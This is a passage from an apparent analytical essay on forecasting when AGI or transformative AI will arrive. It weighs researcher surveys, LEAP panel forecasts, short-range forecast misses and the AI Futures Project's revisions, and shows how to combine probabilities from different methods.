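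This explains many misses in a single year better than several years of misses in the same direction. After 2023, forecasters could see that they had been too low and raise their estimates. If they had adjusted correctly, they would have been about as likely to be too high as too low the next year. Four years of being too low would then happen by chance about 6% of the time. That isn't conclusive, but it suggests that forecasters have been adjusting too little and that it would be a mistake to expect chance alone to correct the errors.

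The misses mostly concern what AI can do, so they are a better reason to raise forecasts of ability than forecasts of social change. Kokotajlo's own record supports this distinction. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario based on detailed reasoning about the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most of what comes next, call its technical predictions "eerily accurate". Kokotajlo has acknowledged that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. This is only one forecaster's record over five years, but a forecast for the 2040s has to be right about both the technology and society.

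## Weigh the judgement of experts and superforecasters

Estimates based on reference classes range from 5% to 57% for the chance of AGI by the end of 2046, and extrapolating a trend can narrow that range only if there is an argument that the trend will last. Forecasters can also ask experts in the field or people with a good forecasting record. They can consider factors that have no past record to extrapolate, such as whether current methods lack something essential or how governments will react. But their answers to long-range questions about AI can shift by decades depending on the wording, so it helps to check the exact question before using a survey's date.

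### Four surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. For the latest round, in December 2024, it emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at one of six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues. AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes them.

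The main question is about *high-level machine intelligence*, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the year by which respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching that point.

| Survey | Respondents | Year of 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
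| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Researchers' forecast date moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. If they simply said "about twenty years" whenever someone asked, it would have moved eight years later. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT came out between them.

Researchers have revised their forecasts towards earlier dates three times in a row. This is weak evidence that they, like the forecasters who underestimated AI year after year, may have been adjusting too little. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would be towards earlier dates one time in eight, and the first revision was only two years.

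The AI Impacts series is a better guide to how expert opinion has moved than comparisons with other surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gave a median of 2040 to 2050 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, based on a poll first reported in 2014. That is similar to the 2024 survey's result, but the two polls asked different people differently worded questions, so the similarity doesn't show that experts' views stayed the same over the decade.

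The respondents know a lot about AI, but AI researchers may have no special skill at forecasting, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their report on the 2023 survey.

### Tasks or occupations, years or probabilities

AI Impacts asked some respondents a different question, which was when they expected the *full automation of labor*, the point at which machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In December 2024, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2098, 56 years later than the 2042 date for high-level machine intelligence. In 2023, the dates were 2116 for full automation and 2047 for high-level machine intelligence.

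An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Both definitions also concern what machines *could* do, so slow adoption by employers shouldn't make the dates differ. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that respondents get their questions at random, so the difference can't be because more cautious people answered about occupations.

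According to Portfolio, the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large but thinks the definitions and wording contribute. "Every task" may make researchers think of tests and demonstrations, while "any occupation" may make them think of surgeons and judges, and of the responsibility and trust those jobs involve. If that is right, the later date includes obstacles that the definition excluded. But people answering about tasks may equally have forgotten how varied a job is. We can't tell from the answers which group thought harder.

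AI Impacts also asks for forecasts in two ways. Half the respondents name the year by which an outcome will have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. The others give the probability that it will happen within a certain number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyzes the 2023 survey and lists the median answers before any processing.

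| Question | Respondents who named a year | Respondents who gave a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Machines better at every task | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| Machines able to do every occupation | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing people within 20 years, or a 10% chance within 50 years, depending on which of four questions they received. Adamczewski found that the media and other writers have reported the tasks result far more often than the occupations result, so most people who have heard of these surveys have heard the earlier date.

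Adamczewski combined both questions and both ways of asking, which gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. These figures describe a median, and individual views varied widely. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. Many respondents thought the chance of all occupations being automated by 2080 or 2100 was near zero, while many others thought it was near 100%. An average can hide this kind of split, since a group in which half say 5% and half say 95% has an average of 50%, even though nobody gave that estimate.

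Other answers are hard to reconcile with one another. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 survey, thezvi complained that respondents' probabilities for milestones by 2043 weren't close to consistent, given that some milestones imply others. He also thought it made no sense to give only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after it could do everything better.

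Most respondents probably worked out these numbers on the spot, so the surveys give little reason to favour 2042 over 2060. They are still good evidence that AI researchers consider human-level AI a serious possibility within a few decades, and that their forecasts have moved towards earlier dates.

### The LEAP panel's two forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. It also surveys the public. Because many questions are about the near future, the institute can score the panelists while it waits for their long-range forecasts to resolve.

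The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a forecasting round that the institute held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panelists forecast the arrival of AGI and METR's 80% time horizon, which then stood at 1.5 hours.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
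| Year AI reaches 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 |
| Chance of AGI before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Year of AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |

The 2050 date depends on a condition that people can easily drop when they quote it. Experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, *if* it did, an even chance of arriving by 2050. That makes the overall chance by 2050 about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. If AGI arrives this century, experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three-quarters before 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, which on a straight line between 2050 and 2065 happens around 2057. (This treats the group's medians as one person's forecast, so it is approximate.)

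The definition is also demanding. A commercially available AI must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. More than half of LEAP's panelists must then agree that such a system exists. A footnote to the same article instead describes the target as AI that outperforms the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard of skill across a narrower range of work.

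A looser definition gives very different results. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% thought AGI already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. The sample is small, and five more months of AI progress may have affected the answers. But nobody could reasonably say LEAP's target has been met while AI agents fail most four- to eight-hour research tasks on their own.

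#### Can both forecasts be right?

In the median forecasts, AGI arrives twenty years after AI that reliably completes a day's programming. At METR's original seven-month pace, the time horizon would double 34 more times in those twenty years. Even if it doubled only every two years after 2030, it would grow from eight hours to about 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work, by 2050. The panelists must therefore expect a severe slowdown or think that AGI requires a great deal that software tests don't measure.

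The word "every" in the definition may account for many of those years. Suppose non-physical work falls into ten kinds, and AI has an 80% chance of meeting the standard in each by 2040. If the ten are independent, the chance of meeting it in all of them is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If one advance would bring success in all ten, the chance is 80%. The real chance is presumably in between, so a forecaster could expect AI to beat professionals at most office jobs by 2040 and still forecast AGI for a decade later. METR found that horizons for screen-based work were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, which shows how uneven AI's abilities can be.

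The two forecasts are therefore consistent, but the panelists may not have reasoned this way. Their reasoning would be clearer if they also forecast intermediate steps, such as when AI will reliably run a month-long project or beat professionals in half of office occupations. A panelist who expects both by 2032 would have to explain what takes the remaining 18 years.

Many panelists seem to think that AI could transform society before it meets LEAP's definition of AGI, so 2050 is not the panel's date for transformative AI. In the same round, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale of technologies. Experts on average gave a 35% chance that it would be as important as electricity, 24% as important as agriculture and 11% as important as the rise of humans. The last two add up to about a 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, while experts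 gave only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander forecasts when AI will be able to do jobs separately from when it will do them. He gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and a 50% chance that it will then take less than ten years for AI to actually do half of those jobs. Someone who disagrees can say which of the two estimates is wrong, which is hard to do with a single date.

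#### A share of votes is not a probability

LEAP's first round, in 2025, shows how a reported forecast can differ in meaning from the question that panelists answered. Panelists read three scenarios for AI in 2030, which the institute called slow, moderate and rapid progress. They estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the results, presented these estimates as probabilities, reporting that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

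Titotal, who had examined the AI 2027 model, was among the critics who objected that panelists had never given a 23% probability of rapid progress. One panelist might be sure that 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and otherwise expect no votes for it. Both would answer 23%, although the first thinks rapid progress has almost no chance of winning the vote. The institute accepted the correction and now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say rapid progress is the closest match.

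Critics also thought the slow scenario was too fast. It had AI doing about half of all eight-hour freelance software jobs and robots making coffee in some homes, with no option for someone who expected less. One of the institute's researchers replied that "best match" covers weaker outcomes too, and that some people thought the slow scenario barely improved on the AI of 2025. The reply is fair, but a panelist who sees that scenario labelled "slow" may still take the label as a hint about what counts as normal.

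The AGI question avoids the first mistake, because panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree. It still depends on a vote, so panelists may expect to spend part of the time until 2050 arguing about whether AGI has arrived.

### How their short-range forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the earliest large test of superforecasters on AI, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts debated threats to humanity and also forecast several nearer events, including the best AI scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Superforecasters gave the actual scores probabilities of 9.3% on MATH, 7.2% on MMLU and 20.1% on QuALITY. Both groups underestimated progress on all three benchmarks,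 according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

The same article describes a forecast that failed almost immediately. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while four earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The panelists were off by five years, but GPT-5.2 had solved only two more problems than the earlier models had together.

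In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from roughly the previous 18 months with what had happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He included his own, some of which he had made as a LEAP panelist.

| Subject and forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
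| METR's 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment (most forecasters) | No large effect yet | No large effect yet |

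Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

#### The 2054 forecast

The most striking miss was in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. Todd reports that its median date for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd's own forecast was also poor. He gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

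The 2054 date was odd even when researchers gave it, because the same survey predicted that machines would be better than people at every task in 2042. Together, the dates imply that AI would outperform mathematicians at all their work for twelve years before it solved one famous problem. That is possible, since a problem might be too hard for anyone, but it's more likely that respondents hadn't compared the two questions. If so, the miss reflects how little thought went into the 2054 date and isn't a reason to subtract 28 years from the survey's other dates.

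#### Forecasts that were right or too fast

Not all forecasters underestimated AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey of forecasts for 2025. On average, respondents were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. According to Epoch AI's analysis of the results, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the questions reflected a worldview like that of AI 2027, so the survey may have attracted people who already expected fast progress.

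AI 2027 predicted faster progress overall than has occurred. Todd says events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which still makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. But its revenue figures were too low: it projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

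Forecasters who predicted the fastest progress look best in these results. A company leader who would have said "very soon" in any year gets as much credit as one with good reasons, and the ranking could reverse if progress slowed in 2027. Forecasters who explained their errors deserve more weight. Todd, for example, traced his errors to two mistakes and says his forecasts improved once he corrected them. He had put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and he hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

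### Do short-range misses make long-range dates too late?

Forecasters keep underestimating AI, and many people conclude from this that AGI will come well before 2050. Whether that follows depends on what the forecasters expected to take so long.

Suppose a forecaster allowed *A* years for AI to gain the abilities that tests measure and *R* years for everything else. If those abilities improve *k* times as fast as the forecaster assumed, the corrected wait is

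$$\frac{A}{k} + R$$

LEAP's time-horizon forecast gives a rough value for *k*. Experts expected the 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, or about 1.2 doublings. Todd predicted six hours, or two doublings, and in October he thought that was on track. If he is right, progress will have been about 1.7 times as fast as the experts expected.

The experts' AGI date was 24 years away. If measured abilities account for the whole wait, dividing by 1.7 leaves 14 years and moves the date from 2050 to 2040. If they account for only four of the 24 years, the date moves to 2048. The same miss can therefore move the date by ten years or by two, depending on the forecaster's assumption, and we can't tell from LEAP's published medians which assumption the experts made.

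A forecaster can also get almost any value of *k* by choosing the benchmark. Todd's FrontierMath forecast allowed more than five years for progress that took about one, so *k* would be close to five. For AI 2027, *k* would be between 0.7 and 0.9. Benchmark scores exaggerate errors because they tend to follow an S-curve, so a score can climb from 10% to 90% in a fairly short time even when ability improves steadily. A forecaster who predicts the underlying ability one year too late may then be 50 points wrong about the score. It is better to measure the error in years or doublings than in points.

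The panelists may also have corrected their forecasts already. Those who gave 2050 and 2047 did so in spring 2026, after several years of surprises, so anyone who moves those dates earlier because of the same surprises may be counting them twice. Superforecasters in particular seem to have learned from their misses. In late 2025, when they disagreed with the experts, the experts usually expected more progress. By May 2026, superforecasters gave earlier dates than the experts for both eight-hour tasks and AGI. Their most common prediction for AI by 2040 also changed, from "technology of the decade" in summer 2025 to "technology of the century" nine months later.

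The panel probably hadn't corrected enough. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured an 80% time horizon of three hours and six minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos, close to the panel's forecast for the end of December. A single strong model can cause a miss like that, but the panel underestimated progress, as forecasters usually have.

LEAP defines AGI mostly by ability, so a system can qualify even if nobody adopts it. Forecasters' short-range record is therefore more relevant to the panel's AGI date than to a forecast of economic change. They have underestimated AI's progress on tests, which is a good reason to move the date earlier if the remaining obstacles resemble the ones AI has been overcoming there. It is a weaker reason if the main obstacle is work that software can't score, where AI has improved less and forecasters have no comparable record of underestimating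 progress.

#### From benchmarks to the economy

Forecasters underestimated AI's revenue and its use at work as well as its test scores, but they didn't make the same error about GDP and employment. One reason is that $100 billion is only about 0.3% of annual US GDP, so forecasters could have been wrong about AI revenue by a factor of three without a noticeable difference in GDP.

Being right so far about AI's effect on GDP is also weak evidence that a forecaster can predict it for 2045, because someone who never expects anything to change would also have predicted no large effect by now.

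Economists' long-range forecasts are mild. HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* describes a survey in which the median economist expected US labor force participation to fall from 62.6% to 61% by 2030 and 58.3% by 2050, partly because the population is aging. To show that this is wrong, a forecaster needs evidence about how much of a job AI takes over and what the worker does next, which AI's mathematics results don't provide.

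Much of the disagreement about AI's effect on jobs seems to come from different expectations of what AI will be able to do at work. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults and Anthropic staff. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work, while only 5% of US workers thought this about their own jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was very similar.

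A surprising benchmark result doesn't necessarily settle the matter. Among US adults, 39% expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, so plenty of people can imagine brilliant AI without expecting it to do most of their job. The share of work tasks people do with AI's help is a more direct test. Todd has forecast that it will be 12% in 2027, about twice the 2025 figure.

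## Combine the estimates, state the result and revise it

A forecaster who has extended a trend, chosen a reference class and read the surveys will have several answers that can't all be right. METR's trend reaches month-long software tasks around the end of this decade, while surveyed AI researchers put the automation of every occupation many decades later. The usual way to combine such answers is a *mixture*, which weights each method by how likely it is to be the right guide and takes the weighted average of their probabilities. Using only the most convincing method would ignore the chance that it is wrong.

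### Average the probabilities, not the dates

Suppose a forecaster asks whether transformative AI will arrive by 2031 or by 2041, and takes three methods seriously. The numbers are invented.

| Method | Weight | Chance by 2031 | Chance by 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast trend | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| Slowing trend | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| Reference class | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Mixture | 100% | 39% | 59% |

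The 39% forecast for 2031 is 0.40 × 80% + 0.35 × 15% + 0.25 × 5%. More than four-fifths of it comes from the fast trend, so it depends mostly on how much the forecaster trusts that trend. Moving 20 points of weight from the fast trend to the reference class lowers the forecasts to 24% for 2031 and 43% for 2041. Taking the 20 points from the slowing trend instead gives 37% and 52%. Whether a forecaster favors the slowing trend or historical comparison therefore makes little difference to the 2031 forecast, but it matters more for 2041.

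Averaging dates works much less well than averaging probabilities. Suppose the fast trend has a median of 2029 and the slowing trend a median of 2041. The reference class gives only a 15% probability by 2041, so its median could be 2150 or 2500, and nobody has thought hard about which. Changing it from 2150 to 2500 moves the weighted average date from 2063 to 2151 but leaves the mixture's probabilities for 2031 and 2041 the same.

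The weights also have to account for overlap between methods. If the forecaster finds another version of the fast trend, based on revenue instead of test scores, its weight should come mainly out of the fast trend's 40%, because both versions fail if spending on AI stops growing. A forecaster who weights every method equally can get almost any result by listing enough variants of a favorite method.

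In August 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast the automated coder using a weighted mixture of its three methods. Each author chose weights for the methods, and coding uplift got the most weight.

The authors then adjusted the results for things the model might have missed. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. The effect is about the same as giving the model 80% of the weight and leaving 20% for the possibility that it is badly wrong, in which case the chance of an automated coder would be 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. I think most allowances for "unknown unknowns" are easier to argue about in this form, because a critic can dispute the 20% weight separately from the probabilities assumed if the model is wrong.

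Such an allowance can also make a forecast worse. The earlier AI 2027 model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland moved his own median to 2030, and in August 2026 he was glad he had. By November he thought a system more capable than that would probably arrive in 2027.

### What a small yearly chance adds up to

The constant-risk formula, 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*, shows how quickly a small yearly chance *f* builds up over *T* years.

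| Chance each year | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 3% | 14% | 46% | 78% |
| 6% | 27% | 71% | 95% |

Annual chances of 1% and 3% both sound like "probably not this year", and few people have a strong feeling about which is right. Over twenty years, though, they compound to about 18% and 46%. Most participants in Tetlock and colleagues' study raised their estimates too little for longer periods, and it is easy to make the same mistake about AI. Someone may consider transformative AI a remote possibility in every single year and wrongly conclude that it is also remote over the whole period to 2046.

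The formula also works in reverse, giving the yearly chance behind a forecast. The mixture's 39% by 2031 works out at about 9% a year for five years. Its rise to 59% by 2041 implies about 4% a year after that, provided transformative AI hasn't already arrived. A forecaster should be able to explain why the yearly chance more than halves.

One explanation for the fall in the yearly chance is that money or chips run short around 2030. But part of the fall would happen anyway, because each year without transformative AI is evidence that the yearly chance is low. If 2031 passes without transformative AI, the fast trend's weight should drop from 40% to 13%, because that outcome had only a 20% chance under that trend. The slowing trend's weight should rise to 48% and the reference class's to 39%. So a long-range forecast that grows more slowly than the constant-risk formula isn't necessarily a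 mistake. The forecaster may be unsure of the yearly chance and lower their estimate of it after each uneventful year.

### Why a median date isn't enough

The mixture passes 50% around 2036 or 2037, in a period when the forecaster thinks transformative AI is comparatively unlikely to arrive. The mixture puts nearly 8 percentage points a year on the period before 2031 and only about 2 points a year on the ten years after it. The median falls in those ten years because it sits between a group of early dates and a group of very late ones. If the forecaster reported only "2036", a reader would probably take it as the time when transformative AI is most likely to arrive.

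The median is also unstable. Moving 20 points of weight from the fast trend to the reference class lowers the 2041 probability by 16 points, a moderate change, but it moves the median from the mid-2030s to an unspecified year after 2041.

Publishing several points on the curve is better than publishing only the median. Scott Alexander, at Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Quoting only 2034 would hide a 25% chance that such AI arrives by 2027 and a 25% chance that it has not arrived by 2045. From 2027 on, these figures amount to a nearly constant chance of about 6% a year that it arrives, if it has not already.

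Alexander also says what each part of the range depends on. The early dates depend on AI speeding up its own development. He calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, because nobody knows how research proceeds when there is far more talent than computing power. The dates somewhat after 2034 allow for particular obstacles. AI might improve more slowly near the top of the human range, where there is less to learn from, or it might need a kind of memory that current workarounds can't supply. He also expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028.

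Alexander puts a quarter of his probability after 2045 because he might be wrong about everything, because he has a habit of assuming that nothing ever happens, and because some smart people, such as the proponents of AI as a normal technology, think very late dates are possible. None of these reasons is a specific mechanism for delay, and most forecasters arrive at their late tails the same way. A good argument against one particular obstacle should therefore reduce the probability in the middle of his range and leave the last quarter mostly unchanged.

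The median time for two successive steps is not generally the sum of their medians. Suppose each step has a 51% chance of taking five years and a 49% chance of taking forty. Each has a median of five years, but if they are independent, the chance that both finish within ten years is only about 26%. A forecaster who adds a median delay for adoption to a median date for a capability will often get a date that is too early.

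A title can cause the same problem as a median. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out in April 2025. The team kept 2027 in the title because it was still his most likely year and would have been annoying to change. Other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and Scott Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

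Adding detail also makes a forecast less likely to be entirely right. A story made of twenty claims, each 90% likely if the ones before it came true, has about a 12% chance of being right throughout. In an interview for jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo said the chance of exactly the AI 2027 scenario happening was extremely small, and that some readers had taken it as more confident than he meant. He would like people to write many scenarios so that readers can see a tree of possibilities. His team ran a contest to encourage this, but it got only about 15 entries, mostly poor ones.

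### Decide in advance what would change the forecast

Nobody can score a forecast for 2041 until 2041, so a forecaster needs *signposts*, earlier events whose outcome would favor one method over another. The most useful signposts are those to which the methods give different probabilities. Suppose the signpost is AI reliably running month-long software projects by the end of 2028. If the fast trend gives this a 90% chance, the slowing trend 30% and the reference class 10%, the mixture gives it 49%.

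| Outcome at the end of 2028 | Weights: fast, slowing, reference class | Chance by 2031 | Chance by 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI runs month-long projects | 73%, 21%, 5% | 62% | 81% |
| It doesn't | 8%, 48%, 44% | 16% | 38% |

The forecaster gets the new weights by multiplying each old weight by the chance that the method gave to what happened, then rescaling them to add up to 100%. This assumes that the signpost changes only how much the forecaster trusts each method, not the forecasts each method makes. If every method gave a signpost the same chance, such as 90%, the weights would stay the same, even if the event seemed impressive.

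Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible results for 2031 average 0.49 × 62% + 0.51 × 16%, or 39%, which is where the forecaster started. This must be true of any consistent forecast, because if you expect on average to be at 50% next year, you already have reason to be at 50% today. A forecaster can be almost sure that their estimate will change without expecting it to rise or fall on average.

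AI forecasters have broken this rule for long stretches. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Alexander told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the date on Metaculus had moved from about 2050 in 2020 to about 2040 a few years later and 2030 by April 2025. Sarma and colleagues find that dates from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have also moved earlier, and they consider the agreement a stronger signal than any one method. I'm less sure how much it adds, because people using all of these methods watched the same chatbots come out. Either way, forecasters who keep moving their dates earlier should correct for that habit before the next surprise.

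The rule applies to probabilities, not to median dates. If an event has a constant 6% chance of happening each year, the median is always about eleven years away, so the median date moves a year later for every year that passes without the event. A forecaster whose date slips like this may not be making a mistake.

### How the AI Futures Project has revised its dates

The AI Futures Project is a good case study because it publishes changes to its forecasts and the reasons for them. The table gives the medians of its two best-known forecasters, except in the last row.

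| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The forecasts are hard to compare because they use different milestones. An automated coder is a somewhat weaker system than a superhuman coder, so the move to later dates in 2025 was larger than it looks. A *superhuman AI researcher* is a much stronger system, roughly good enough that a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The assumptions also changed. Before August 2026, the authors hadn't settled whether their dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown.

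The spring revision had specific causes, which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists. METR had revised its tasks and measured new models, and both pointed to faster growth. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. That last change alone removes about one and a half doublings, or six months at his new pace, and it rests on an impression of one model. (Outside the tests, Anthropic's coding agent had reached $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release, which counted as well.)

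November's change was bigger and rested mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder started in June 2027, so he gave even this easier milestone only about a 10% chance of arriving sooner. In November, he thought the harder milestone would probably arrive by the end of 2027. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028.

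Lifland and colleagues used several methods to reach the new date. They made simple extrapolations from, for example, staff reports of how much AI helps and Anthropic's figures on the share of research tasks at each level of automation. These put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The team also ran its existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In those futures, the median arrival was February 2027. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later, because the speed-up was then growing more slowly than in most of the futures they had kept.

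Keeping only the simulations that match the evidence is a legitimate way to revise a forecast, and it works like the change of weights in the signpost example. But here, even in the fastest version of the model, less than 4% of the simulations had matched. When so few remain, some may match for the wrong reasons, and the authors couldn't determine why their model had missed. The result also depends on METR's estimate, which had a wide plausible range.

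The project has moved its forecast date later once and earlier more than once, giving reasons each time, which is better than a date that always drifts one way. The date has also moved a long way in nineteen months. I think the current date is good evidence that 2027 deserves serious weight, and the history of revisions is a reason to keep the range around that date wide.

#### Erdil's later date

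In Patel's more recent podcast discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gives a median of 2040 for full automation. His estimate has also moved earlier. In a 2025 essay he put the automation of remote work about 20 years away, and in conversation that spring Patel quoted him a figure of 30 years, which gives a range of 2045 to 2055.

The two sides are closer than their dates of 2027 and 2040 suggest, because a forecast with a median of 2040 can include a 20% chance of enormous change within about two years. Patel reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil himself put the chance of such an explosion, driven by software alone, at 10% to 20% over the next three years. If we take the 20% and assume that an explosion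 would lead to full automation well before 2040, Erdil needs only a 37.5% chance of full automation by 2040 in all other cases to reach an even chance overall.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI can keep speeding up its own development with a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence so far is too weak to be highly confident that it can. Kokotajlo expects companies to fully automate AI research first, which he thinks is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He thinks faster progress would then remove AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing so much data to learn. An outsider who trusts them equally would put the chance of an explosion before 2029 at 35% or a little more.

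### Grade the scenario and adjust its speed

A detailed scenario can be checked long before the period it covers ends. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 with what had happened and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

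The average covers very different results. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, while the scenario had leading companies reaching that level in June. The result also depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58% to 66%, while treating each one separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

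Kokotajlo uses the pace as a separate forecasting method. If events continue at 75% of the scenario's speed, the automated coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. In August he was encouraged that these results roughly agreed with those of his other methods.

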